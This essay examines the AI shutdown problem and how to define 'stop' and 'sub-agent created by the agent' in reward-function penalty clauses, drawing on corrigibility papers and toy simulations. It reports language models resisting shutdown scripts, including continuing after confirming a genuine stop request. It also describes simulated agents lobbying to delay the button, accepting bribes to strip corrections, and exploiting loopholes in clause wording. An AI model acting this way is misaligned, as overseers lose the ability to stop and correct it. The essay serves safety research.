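# Defining "stop" and "sub-agent created by the agent" in penalty clauses for AI shutdown

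## The shutdown button and the clause about sub-agents

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to and still does useful work. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) breaks this into three requirements: the agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the press, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that never does anything would easily meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is meeting them in an agent that is also competent.

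Agents that can build or launch other machines make the problem harder, because the button may stop the agent but leave those machines running. One remedy is a penalty clause, a term in the agent's reward function that subtracts reward when a specified condition holds. Here the condition is that the agent has created a sub-agent that nobody can stop. A sub-agent is, roughly, another system that pursues all or part of a goal and exists because of what the main agent, the one with the button, did. The clause is short, but most of the work is defining "stop" and "sub-agent created by the agent" precisely enough that an agent seeking high reward cannot satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose.

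### Why an agent would avoid its own button

A reward function gives a number to each step of the world's history. A reward-maximising agent looks at the actions open to it and picks the one with the highest expected total,

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nothing else enters into the choice. The agent may know perfectly well that its operators meant something different, and that knowledge changes its behaviour only so far as the reward function gives points for acting on it.

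An agent like this has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because it collects more reward running than switched off. This holds for almost any reward function one might write down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) therefore treat resistance to shutdown as the default, and call an agent corrigible if it instead tolerates or assists correction. They add that the problem appears only in agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or misleading the programmers. Thornley's theorems make the default more precise. Under some innocuous-seeming conditions on its preferences, an agent will act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will act to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects afterwards.

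How far this applies to real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying switched on can serve one of those goals without serving the whole set, so the conclusion needs assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight each has. That seems right about agents in general, but it doesn't help with an agent whose single reward function counts cars, which is the kind of agent for which people have proposed penalty clauses.

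Experiments with language models give the default some support, though less than the most quoted figures suggest. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, but that an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs, and its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

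*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded working sessions and gave the models a tool to check whether the request came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, and no model complied every time. Some confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work, which may not have been their actual reason.

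Both experiments concern the agent's own conduct. For Biyani and colleagues, any reply that chooses termination counts as a stop, even if a process the model launched earlier is still running.

A shutdown button acts on a particular machine or program by cutting the power, ending the process, or switching the agent to a different reward function. A second machine with its own power supply and controller keeps going unless its maker connected it to the same signal. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this vocabulary suits an escalator better than an AI agent. An agent's activity is spread over models, tools, cloud services and other people's systems, so halting it at one site may leave it running at another. Even a successful halt leaves behind tasks the agent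 had already scheduled and instructions it had already sent.

None of this requires any intention to escape, but an agent can also have a reason to build outside the button's reach. Reward functions usually score what happens in the world, so a car earns the same points whoever assembled it. If the agent expects to be switched off, building a machine that will keep producing cars afterwards is nearly as good as staying on. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* gives this as a reason not to let an agent simply follow its normal goal until the button is pressed, since it might create child agents that pursue the same goal and resist shutdown. A digital agent can more easily copy itself to new servers, a possibility that the published version of *The shutdown problem* mentions.

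### The five desiderata of 2015

Soares and colleagues turned these worries into conditions on the complete utility function $U$ that the agent maximises. They build $U$ from a normal part, $U_N$, and a shutdown part, $U_S$, each of which scores a whole history. Later work mostly scores the world step by step and writes $R_N$ for the reward function in force before the press and $R_S$ for the one in force after it. Reworded slightly, the conditions are these:

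1. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. $U$ must give it an incentive to build sub-agents or successors only to the extent that these, too, shut down on command.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise $U_N$.

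An agent can err by preventing the button press or by causing it, depending on the size of the reward for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing deliberate harm until its programmers react. An indifference correction removes both incentives by adding a term that makes the agent expect the same score whether or not the button is pressed.

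The fourth condition introduces sub-agents. It restricts what the agent may have a reason to build, but doesn't require it to build anything. It covers both helpers and successors, such as a rewritten version of the agent that takes over its work. Because a helper can build helpers of its own, the condition must apply to those as well. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls everything that descends from an agent in this way "secondary agents" and interprets the requirement as recursive, so each new agent must be corrigible and must pass the property on.

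The indifference correction is useful against meddling with the button, but it fails this condition completely. Soares and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that is about to start a construction project, in which heavy machinery will run on software the agent writes itself. The agent could write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the button. If doing so would slightly reduce its normal reward, the agent will not do it, however severely $U_S$ penalizes machinery that keeps running, because the correction compensates the agent for whatever it stands to lose under $U_S$. *Human Control* (2023) repeats this diagnosis and credits causal indifference, a refinement from 2016, with giving the agent a reason to avoid incorrigible sub-agents.

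An agent's effort to make its machines stoppable is also in tension with the fifth condition, because the agent is not maximising $U_N$ during that time. The list does not specify how much effort is right. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions. Holtman, whose clause is discussed here, later claimed to have one. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that no single reward function of the ordinary kind can meet all five across a certain class of environments. The class includes an action that lets the agent permanently replace its own reward with a higher constant, and catastrophic states that the function wrongly scores as positive. Holtman's proof assumes that the agent's chosen actions do not change its reward function, so the two results do not apply to the same set of environments.

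Behind all five conditions stands an assumption about the word "shutdown". In the simplest 2015 model there are three steps. The agent acts; it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button; it acts again. The programmers already possess a predicate, $\mathrm{Sh}$, that is true of exactly those final actions that constitute a shutdown. Writing $a_2$ for the final action, the utility after a press is then

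$$U_S = \begin{cases} c_{\text{high}} & \text{if } \mathrm{Sh}(a_2) \\ c_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $c_{\text{high}}$ greater than $c_{\text{low}}$. A footnote to the paper calls the assumption of a ready-made $U_S$ unrealistic, because defining safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right. As a simplification it is fair enough, since the paper is about how to combine $U_N$ with $U_S$ and not about what $U_S$ should contain.

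Besides having unknown content, the predicate $\mathrm{Sh}$ has the wrong form for sub-agents. It takes one argument, the final action of one agent. An agent that builds an unstoppable digger at the first step and powers itself down at the last satisfies $\mathrm{Sh}$, even though the digger keeps running. Soares and colleagues recognize this and change their model for sub-agents so that $U_S$ also depends on the agent's earlier action, for instance on whether it constructed a successor that nobody can shut down. "Stopped" then has to describe other things in the world besides the agent, and somebody has to specify which.

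### The car factory and the engine line

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, a paper first posted in 2019, works with an example small enough to compute. An agent runs a car factory over 25 time steps. In each step its assembly line can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. The people of this toy world prefer petrol cars at first, discover their disadvantages, and, if the agent does not interfere, decide at the end of step 6 that petrol production should stop. They then press a button. Before the press a new petrol car earns 2 points; after it, minus 2. An electric car earns 1 throughout:

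$$R_N = 2 \times (\text{new petrol cars}) + 1 \times (\text{new electric cars})$$

$$R_S = -2 \times (\text{new petrol cars}) + 1 \times (\text{new electric cars})$$

Holtman suggests reading the press as a new law against the sale of petrol cars and the numbers as profit margins.

The default reason to resist falls straight out of the arithmetic. A step of petrol production before the press brings 20 points, and the best that the agent can do in a step after the press is 10, from electric cars. Every step of delay is therefore worth 10 points before discounting. The agent can also lobby the people to postpone their decision, which costs it one petrol car per step, or 2 points, and in Holtman's simulations the uncorrected agent does lobby. (The button in this example is narrower than an off switch. The agent is supposed to go on building electric cars after the press, so what has to stop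 is an activity and not the machine.)

Suppose the agent builds a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent. If the line makes petrol cars and ignores stop signals, it will produce ten unwanted cars in every step after the button press, and $R_S$ will subtract 20 points per step. Over the remaining 19 steps, that comes to 380 points before discounting. Whether this influences the agent's decision to build the line depends on where the penalty appears in the full reward function.

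Holtman then changes one detail. The second line makes only petrol engines.

| Output in one time step | Points under $R_N$ | Points under $R_S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| 10 petrol engines, not built into cars | 0 | 0 |

Before the button press, the engines go into cars that count toward the agent's score. After the press, the main agent switches to electric cars as it should, but an engine line that cannot receive a stop signal keeps producing unneeded engines. Because $R_S$ counts finished cars, the unstoppable line does not lower the agent's score. Holtman concludes that none of the agents designed so far in the paper has any incentive to give the engine line a stop function, even those that correctly avoid building an unstoppable car line. If installing the stop function uses even a small amount of resources, the agent has a reason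 to leave it out.

Designers could patch $R_S$ by subtracting points for engines, but the next production line might make gearboxes or mine the ore for the steel. An agent that divides a large task into parts will produce intermediate goods that its designers never listed, and a reward function based on a list of products will miss them. A clause about the machines themselves is attractive because it would apply whatever they make.

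### The clause

Holtman's suggestion is brief. The reward function could contain penalty clauses that apply if the world contains "any sub-agent, originally created by the agent, that cannot be stopped". He allows for the clause in $R_S$ or in a separate correction term that acts before the press, and he warns at once that both "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" need definitions "with as few loopholes as possible". He offers no formula. A schematic one, not in his notation, would be

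$$R_S^{*} = R_S - K \times \#\{\, z : \mathrm{Sub}(z) \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Created}(z) \ \text{and}\ \text{not}\ \mathrm{Stoppable}(z) \,\}$$

Here $z$ ranges over the things in the world, # means "the number of", and $K$ is a positive penalty. $\mathrm{Sub}(z)$ holds if $z$ is a sub-agent, $\mathrm{Created}(z)$ if the main agent created it, and $\mathrm{Stoppable}(z)$ if it would stop when ordered to. For the engine line as Holtman describes it, all three tests give the intended results, and the agent loses $K$ points for every step the line exists.

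The formula's penalty grows with the number of machines that cannot be stopped. Holtman's words would also fit a flat penalty, but then an agent with one unstoppable line could add a second without further penalty. In keeping with the words "cannot be stopped", the formula tests whether a line can be stopped, not whether it has stopped. A running line that would halt on command therefore incurs no penalty, which is what one wants before the button is pressed. After the press, one presumably also wants the line to have halted, but the clause as worded does not require it.

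Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold, and the engine line shows how.

Suppose the agent leaves out the line's controller and runs the machinery from a fixed timer. The agent made the line, and stop orders have no effect on it. But nothing in the line pursues a goal, so $\mathrm{Sub}(z)$ is arguably false, which would make the count zero.

Suppose the controller stays in, but the agent lends the money and the drawings to an outside firm, which builds a sub-agent that cannot be stopped. The factory's agent can then fairly claim not to have created it.

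The agent could also build the production line itself, including its controller, and add a stop function that halts production for one time step and then restarts it. Any inspector who sends the signal will see the line stop. $\mathrm{Stoppable}(z)$ is then true on a natural reading, but engines accumulate as before.

Because the conditions are joined by "and", reading any one of them in the agent's favour excludes the machine from the count and reduces the charge from $K$ to zero. The agent does not have to be scheming for this to happen. It may choose a timer over a controller with a working stop function only because the timer is slightly cheaper.

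Defining "created by the agent" too broadly also causes problems. If the phrase covered every firm that had ever bought a part from the factory, the agent would avoid a penalty of $K$ points per step for each unstoppable machine it disabled among its customers. This would give it a motive to interfere with other people's property.

Holtman did not include the clause in the agent whose corrigibility he proves. He assumes that a capable agent will usually prefer sub-agents it can stop and redirect when they work on sub-goals, and he welcomes further safety layers. The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* takes a similar approach, starting from a reward function that penalises the creation of agents that are not recursively corrigible. This requires more of a sub-agent than a working stop function, but someone still has to decide which systems descend from the agent and which of those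 accept correction.

There are four main responses to the difficulty. Holtman proposes defining the terms, which could start from property rights and basic physical measures such as motion. Soares and colleagues would avoid such penalties, arguing that a penalty leaves the unwanted incentive in place and rewards the agent for finding whatever the wording misses. A third response is to penalise the agent's overall influence on the world, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing, so that nobody has to say which things are sub-agents. Finally, designers could try to make whatever the agent builds obey the same stop order, so that no clause has to identify sub-agents.

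## How the place and size of a penalty change what the agent does

Even a penalty clause that counts exactly the machines it should can have no effect on what the agent builds. An agent reacts to a penalty only if it lowers the expected total reward of some available action, and other terms in the reward function can make up for the loss. So the first thing to settle is where in the reward function the clause goes, because in some places the size of the penalty $K$ makes no difference.

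### Why the indifference correction cancels the penalty

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, let $a_1$ be the agent's first action, $o$ its observation of the button and $a_2$ its final action. With the indifference correction $f$, the agent's utility function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody has pressed} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody has} \end{cases}$$

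$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

where $E[\,\cdot\,;\, a_1]$ is the expected value once the agent has taken action $a_1$. The first part of $f$ is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect to score if nobody pressed. The second part takes away what it expects to score under $U_S$ after a press. In the case of a press, the agent therefore expects

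$$E[U_S \mid \text{press}] + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$$

The two $U_S$ terms cancel, so the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It chooses its first action only by that score, which Soares and colleagues call $v_N(a_1)$.

Unfortunately, this removes $U_S$ from every decision the agent makes before the press, not only from decisions about the button. The value $v_S(a_1)$ is the score the agent expects under $U_S$ after a press. By Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper, if one first action is better by $\varepsilon$ under $v_N$ and another is better by $\delta$ under $v_S$, the agent takes the one that is better under $v_N$, no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is or how large $\delta$ is.

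The construction machinery is a good test because the agent writes the control software before anyone presses the shutdown button. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that including a stop function reduces the agent's normal reward by 1 point, and that $U_S$ subtracts a million points if the machinery keeps running after the button is pressed.

| | Software without a stop function | Software with a stop function |
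|---|---|---|
| Expected normal score, $v_N$ | 100 | 99 |
| Expected score under $U_S$ after a press, $v_S$ | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction, $f = v_N - v_S$ | 1,000,100 | 99 |
| Expected total after a press, $v_S + f$ | 100 | 99 |

The agent leaves the stop function out. Raising the penalty to a billion does not change this, because the correction rises by the same amount. The correction would also cancel the penalty from a perfectly worded clause inside $U_S$.

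Such a clause does work after the button is pressed. The correction depends on $a_1$ but not on $a_2$, so it is constant by then and the agent acts on $U_S$ alone. The agent would build no more unstoppable machines, and would accept some loss to halt any it could still reach. But the software on the building site already ignores the signal, so the penalty comes too late to affect the decision it was meant to influence.

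Soares and colleagues don't treat this as a slip in the formula, because an agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser before the press has to take the extra $\varepsilon$, as a real $U_N$-maximiser would. *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style Arbital article on the same problem, attributes it to the minus sign in $f$, which makes the correction larger when outcomes are worse under $U_S$. The article recommends suspicion of any design that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. It also concludes that an agent that can rewrite itself would not bother to keep its own shutdown function.

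It is also unsafe to assume that $\varepsilon$ will be zero or negative. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder form of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the system would expect on reaching the point where the button takes effect. This form also fails to make systems preserve their shutdown properties in sub-agents. Theorem 6 requires only a slight benefit from avoiding the button, and Carey points out that there may be one, since the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

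### Holtman's correction and the second assembly line

The 2015 correction has another defect, caused by the "no press" condition in the bonus. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, so the bonus is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not make heads more likely.

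Holtman avoids this by looking forward from the state of the world at the moment of the press. Let $V(R, x)$ be the discounted total that an agent maximising $R$ can expect from state $x$ onwards. In slightly simplified notation, his correction is

$$f_c(x) = V(R_N', x) - V(R_S, x)$$

The agent receives the correction term $f_c$ once, in the first step after the button press. $R_N'$ is the normal reward $R_N$ plus an optional extra term $g$, which can be zero. Holtman put the arm into his simulated car factory, with a gamble that produced either 20 cars or none instead of the usual 10. Under a correction modelled on the 2015 one, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Under $f_c$, it refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled at 60%, as an ordinary expected-value maximiser would.

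$f_c$ does no better on sub-agents, though. After the press, the agent expects $V(R_S, x) + f_c(x)$, which equals $V(R_N', x)$ and so again does not depend on $R_S$. Before the press, the agent plans roughly as if the press would never come. In one run, it gave up production in step 6 to double the capacity of its petrol line, although the people banned petrol cars at the end of that step and it never used the improvement. In another, some process was going to disable its electric-car production at step 10, after the press. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by giving up one car, but it chose not to.

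(The minus sign causes trouble here as well. Holtman found that the agent can gain by building a device that detects an agent running on $R_S$ and sabotages its electric-car production. The device would never operate in reality, because the real agent runs on the combined reward function. It operates only inside the calculation of $V(R_S, x)$, where it lowers the figure and so raises $f_c$. He removes the problem with a revised correction in which no such device can affect the calculation.)

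To make the agent protect its electric-car production, Holtman uses the free slot in $R_N'$:

$$g_c(x) = \begin{cases} -10{,}000 & \text{if } V(R_S, x) < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent loses 10,000 points in any step where an agent maximising $R_S$, starting from the present state of the world, couldn't expect to collect at least 5. This penalty is part of $R_N'$, so it counts before the button is pressed. It also counts inside the bonus $V(R_N', x)$, which nothing cancels. Since the penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, it gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay the press. With $g_c$ in place, the agent gave up the one car.

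The same term affects what the agent builds. Holtman let the agent interrupt production at step 3 to build a second line, run by a sub-agent, that could make only petrol cars. The agent could choose a sub-agent that halts on a signal or, at the same cost, one that cannot receive signals.

| Correction | Second line the agent builds | Does it lobby over the button? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stoppable | Yes |
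| $f_c$ | Either; it is indifferent | No |
| $f_c$ with $g_c$ | Stoppable | No |
| $0.9 \times f_c$ | Stoppable | A little |

The result for $f_c$ with $g_c$ looks like what a penalty should produce, but it's weak evidence about how big the penalty should be. Both lines cost the same, so the agent under $f_c$ was indifferent between them, and a penalty of a single point would have made it choose the stoppable one. The simulation would have been more informative if the stop function had cost something.

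There is also a loss that $g_c$ ignores. The stop signal takes one step to arrive. The uncorrected agent can predict the press, so it sends the signal a step early. The agents with $f_c$, with or without $g_c$, wait until after the press, so the second line makes another ten petrol cars, for which $R_S$ subtracts 20 points. This loss is far too small to bring the attainable reward below 5.

### Letting part of the penalty through

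The last row of the table is a compromise. If the agent receives only nine tenths of the correction, then after a press it expects

$$V(R_S, x) + 0.9\,\big(V(R_N', x) - V(R_S, x)\big) = 0.9\,V(R_N', x) + 0.1\,V(R_S, x)$$

The agent now counts a tenth of $R_S$ in the decisions it makes before the press. An unstoppable line that will lose 20 points a step under $R_S$ loses 2 points a step in the agent's planning, which is enough to make the agent choose the stoppable line.

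The same leak gives the agent a stake in whether the button is pressed. Whenever $V(R_S, x)$ is lower than $V(R_N', x)$, the agent loses a tenth of the difference if the button is pressed. In Holtman's run, the agent spent two steps lobbying, giving up one petrol car each time, and the press came after step 8 instead of step 6.

Adding a penalty clause to $R_S$ could make this much worse. Suppose the receiver on a line breaks, leaving the agent with an unstoppable machine through no choice of its own. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an unlimited number of steps, a penalty of $K$ per step adds up to $10K$, and a tenth of that is $K$, so the agent now loses $K$ points if anyone presses the button. If $K$ is 10,000, the agent has a strong reason to prevent the press just when its operators may want to press. A clause in $g$ would penalize the agent for the broken receiver whether or not anyone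 pressed, which would give it a reason to repair the receiver but no reason to prevent a press.

Arbital discusses a related scheme that weights the two utility functions in fixed proportions, such as 75% normal and 25% shutdown, whatever the real probability of a press. This agent has no incentive to change that probability. But it can score better by making the press depend on a bad event, as with the coin. If an asteroid is very likely to hit the Earth, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then plans as if the strike had become much less likely.

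Causal indifference avoids some of this by a different calculation. The agent imagines that somebody sets the button from outside, once to "not pressed" and once to "pressed", and adds the two results:

$$E[R_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + E[R_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]$$

The operator "do" marks an event that the agent treats as independent of its own actions. No term in this sum subtracts $R_S$, so the penalty remains in the total. With the numbers from the construction site, the agent scores 100 minus a million for software without a stop function and 99 for software with one. It therefore includes the stop function, and would do so for any penalty above 1 point.

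*Human Control* gives a general proof that, under causal indifference, a large enough penalty $k$ for failing to shut down works. The proof assumes that obedience is possible. It also assumes that, once $k$ is large, people will ask for shutdown whenever they should under the agent's best plan, and will be no worse off than a neutral baseline if the agent stops. The comparable theorem for ordinary indifference needs the much stronger assumption that no plan which is best for the normal reward ever destroys the ability to stop. An agent that can write software for heavy machinery easily breaks that assumption.

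The proof also gives a size that is sufficient. If $\eta$ is the most normal reward that the agent can expect, and $p$ is the probability that a given plan leaves something running after a stop order, then the penalty outweighs any gain from that plan once

$$k > \frac{2\eta}{p}$$

This bound applies when $\eta$ is at least one half. With $\eta$ at 100, $k$ must be above 200 for a machine that never stops, and above 200,000 for a machine that ignores one order in a thousand. The bound is cautious, and smaller penalties will often be enough, but it correctly indicates that rarer failures need larger penalties to influence the agent.

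Causal indifference has its own problems. *Human Control* gives an example of an agent that manipulates its operator to escape a shutdown the operator would otherwise have requested. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it assigns a very low probability to the world it is actually in. The proof's "shut down" event already covers the agent and all its sub-agents, so someone must have defined "shut down" and "sub-agent" beforehand.

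### What a threshold misses

Holtman's $g_c$ measures how much reward would be left after a button press, not how many machines are unstoppable. It penalizes the agent only when too little reward would be left.

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a factory that runs for ever. After a press the agent earns 10 points a step from electric cars, worth

$$10 + 9 + 8.1 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100$$

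Now suppose that before the press the agent builds a line which nobody can stop or dismantle, and which makes $n$ petrol cars a step. Under $R_S$ each of those cars costs 2 points, so the attainable total is

$$V(R_S, x) = \frac{10 - 2n}{1 - 0.9} = 100 - 20n$$

| Unwanted petrol cars per step | Attainable under $R_S$ | Charge under $g_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 per step |
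| 10 | −100 | 10,000 per step |

The line that makes four cars a step is as unstoppable as the one that makes five, but it isn't penalised. $g_c$ penalised the line in Holtman's simulation because it made ten cars a step, well above the cut-off.

The agent can also avoid the penalty by making more electric cars. If it doubles its electric-car production to 20 a step, an unstoppable line making nine petrol cars a step leaves 2 points a step, or 20 in all, and the penalty disappears. The people who pressed the button get more electric cars, but also nine petrol cars a step that they didn't want.

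Raising the threshold to 90 would not fix the problem in Holtman's factory, which runs for only 25 steps. In the endless case, one unwanted car a step would be enough to trigger the charge. But in a finite run, the attainable total shrinks as the end approaches. With 21 steps left, even a factory with no petrol line can collect only about 89 points under $R_S$. From step 5 onwards, the agent would incur the charge whatever it did, so the charge could not influence its choices.

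$g_c$ is more useful when combined with the clause. $R_S$ doesn't count the engine line's output, so the line alone leaves the attainable total at 100 and $g_c$ adds no penalty for it. If $R_S$ contains a clause that subtracts $K$ per step for each unstoppable sub-agent, the total becomes $100 - 10K$. When $K$ is 9, the total is 10 and the agent gets no penalty before the press, but when $K$ is 10, the total is 0 and $g_c$ applies the full penalty of 10,000.

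So a clause in $R_S$ can influence the agent before the press, provided that $g_c$ is there to pass the effect on. But $K$ has no effect before the press unless it exceeds a cut-off, and raising it further changes nothing. The cut-off also moves whenever the agent's electric-car earnings change. A clause placed directly in $g$ is simpler. It penalizes the agent by $K$ for every unstoppable machine in every step from the moment the machine exists.

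### A penalty is a price

When a penalty clause is placed where it can affect the agent's choices, a larger penalty deters the agent more. The best evidence for this comes from a different penalty in Holtman's paper, which applies to tampering with the reward function.

Holtman adds a creature called the Bribal Cat to the toy world. Just before step 3, it offers the agent new petrol cars if the agent will replace $f_c$ with no correction. Holtman tried bribes in steps of two cars, and the agent turned down four cars but accepted six. The agent then lobbied to postpone the press, as an uncorrected agent does.

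Holtman then subtracted 10,000 points for any change to the reward function and repeated the offers. This time the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2 points, so the penalty raised the number of cars the agent required by exactly 5,000. The agent would still accept a change to its reward function if offered enough cars.

These runs did not involve sub-agents, but the same arithmetic applies to any term that enters the sum directly. An agent under a clause in $g$ will build an unstoppable machine whenever the machine adds more points than the clause subtracts. The Cat's penalty applied once, at the moment of the change, whereas a clause about existing machines applies at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an unlimited number of steps, 10,000 points a step are worth 100,000 at the start, or 50,000 petrol cars.

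A suitable $K$ is easy to find in the car factory. A second petrol line brings in 20 points a step, or 200 over an endless future, so any $K$ above 20 outweighs everything the line could earn. Outside a toy world, nobody knows the largest gain an agent could make by leaving out a stop function. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about fixed balances between running and shutting down, which are no use if the agent later wins the lottery.

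Holtman gives two reasons not to make the penalty for changing the reward function very large, and both also apply to using a very large $K$ for sub-agents.

The first is waste, because an agent with a very high penalty will divert resources to guard against remote hazards, such as his example of a giant meteorite strike. For the clause, the hazard would be anything that might knock out a stop receiver. To prevent a permanent failure, an agent will give up points up to the probability of that failure times the discounted penalty, which is $10K$ in the endless factory. If the failure has a one-in-a-million chance, the agent would give up a thousandth of a point to prevent it when $K$ is 100, and 10,000 points when $K$ is a billion. Since 10,000 points is fifty times what its petrol line could ever earn, the agent would stop making cars and build bunkers for its receivers.

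The second is blackmail. Holtman imagines an attacker who threatens to modify the agent's reward function unless the agent hands over two cars, which are worth 4 points. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent does better to hand them over if it thinks the threat has more than about a one in 2,500 chance of being carried out. If the penalty is a hundred times higher, that threshold falls to one in 250,000. Someone who threatened to jam the receiver on an assembly line could blackmail an agent with a large $K$ in the same way.

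Soares and colleagues raised a related worry in a 2015 footnote. They write that one cannot simply require an agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down if asked. Such an agent would meet the fourth condition on their list but badly fail the fifth, which requires useful work.

Some later work does not rely on a single penalty value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides the agent's objective into five ranked parts: deference to the operators, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that a higher part always outweighs the lower ones, which is possible only because the task reward has an upper limit. *Human Control* goes further and replaces the penalty with a constraint. The agent may consider only plans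 under which everything stops with probability one when ordered. No reward can lead such an agent to violate the constraint, but the guarantee holds only if some plan satisfies it. An agent that works with real machines may have no such plan, because machines occasionally fail.

Both approaches keep the trade-off Holtman describes. An agent that ranks stoppability strictly above its task will give up any amount of the task for the smallest improvement in stoppability, unless someone decides which improvements are too small to count. If the agent instead weighs a penalty against its task, the designers make that decision when they choose the penalty's size, $K$.

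## The case for defining the terms by property and physical activity

Even a penalty of the right size in the right place needs a test for which machines count. Holtman suggests basing the test on who owns a machine and how much it is moving, so that nobody has to decide whether it is an agent, who created it, or what it means for it to have stopped. He gives the idea only a few sentences and no formula, but it is the most concrete proposal so far for defining the terms.

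### A clause as one layer among several

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical factories require several layers of protection because any single layer can fail. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes these layers as subsystems with independent failure modes that together drive down a risk. By that standard, a clause about sub-agents is worth having if it catches some unstoppable machines that other safeguards miss. If the clause and another safeguard each miss one dangerous machine in five, and their failures are unrelated, one in 25 gets past both.

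One such safeguard could be the price of parts. Holtman notes that if an agent normally builds sub-agents from components it buys on the open market, society could ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always cheaper. A market price and a term in a reward function fail for different reasons, so multiplying their probabilities of failure is roughly reasonable. This is much less reasonable for two clauses in the same reward function, because the agent looks for the plan with the highest total score, and that plan will tend to avoid both clauses.

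People can also repair a clause after it fails. Holtman's later design gives the agent an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function, for instance to close a loophole. Holtman warns that people may not survive the discovery of some loopholes, so the first version still matters.

The same paper explains why physical definitions help. Designers can protect a vase from a mobile robot by building a sensor that detects a broken vase and attaching a penalty to its reading. They can't build a sensor for "unwanted manipulation of people", although they might detect particular forms of it, such as a robot restraining someone on the way to the terminal. "Sub-agent" seems closer to manipulation than to a broken vase, whereas an ordinary meter can measure how much power a machine draws.

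### The hobby club and the boundary

Holtman introduces property with an example about people. The agent that runs the car factory starts a hobby club and subsidises it. The members build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into the agent's petrol cars. Then someone presses the button. The agent will probably stop the subsidies, but does it have the right to disband the club? If it does, and the members want to start another club with their own money, must the agent stop them?

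On a literal reading of a clause about creation, the club counts as a sub-agent because it exists because of the agent and pursues one of the agent's sub-goals. The club has no stop function, so the agent loses $K$ points in every step until the club is gone. Alarmingly, this gives the agent a reason to break up a group of people who are enjoying themselves.

Holtman proposes adding penalty clauses that keep the agent's sphere separate from other people's, with property rights as a possible starting point. The subsidy is the agent's money, so it ends. If the agent owns the workshop and the lathes, it must switch the lathes off, and it can refuse to take any more engines. But it has no right to enter the members' garages, confiscate their tools or forbid them to meet, and it is not responsible for the second club. An activity that the agent started may therefore keep producing engines after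 the button is pressed. That seems right to members and non-members only if other people can deal with the club by the same ordinary means as any other club.

The boundary between the agent's property and everyone else's has to be clear before anyone presses the stop button. If the agent has lent out half its lathes without recording it, switching off its own property may mean switching off someone else's. Holtman calls processes mixed in this way "intertwined", and his clauses would penalise the mixing itself. An agent under such a clause would keep an inventory, label what it lends and avoid arrangements with unclear ownership. This would rule out some useful cooperation, since a shared workshop may be the cheapest way to make engines.

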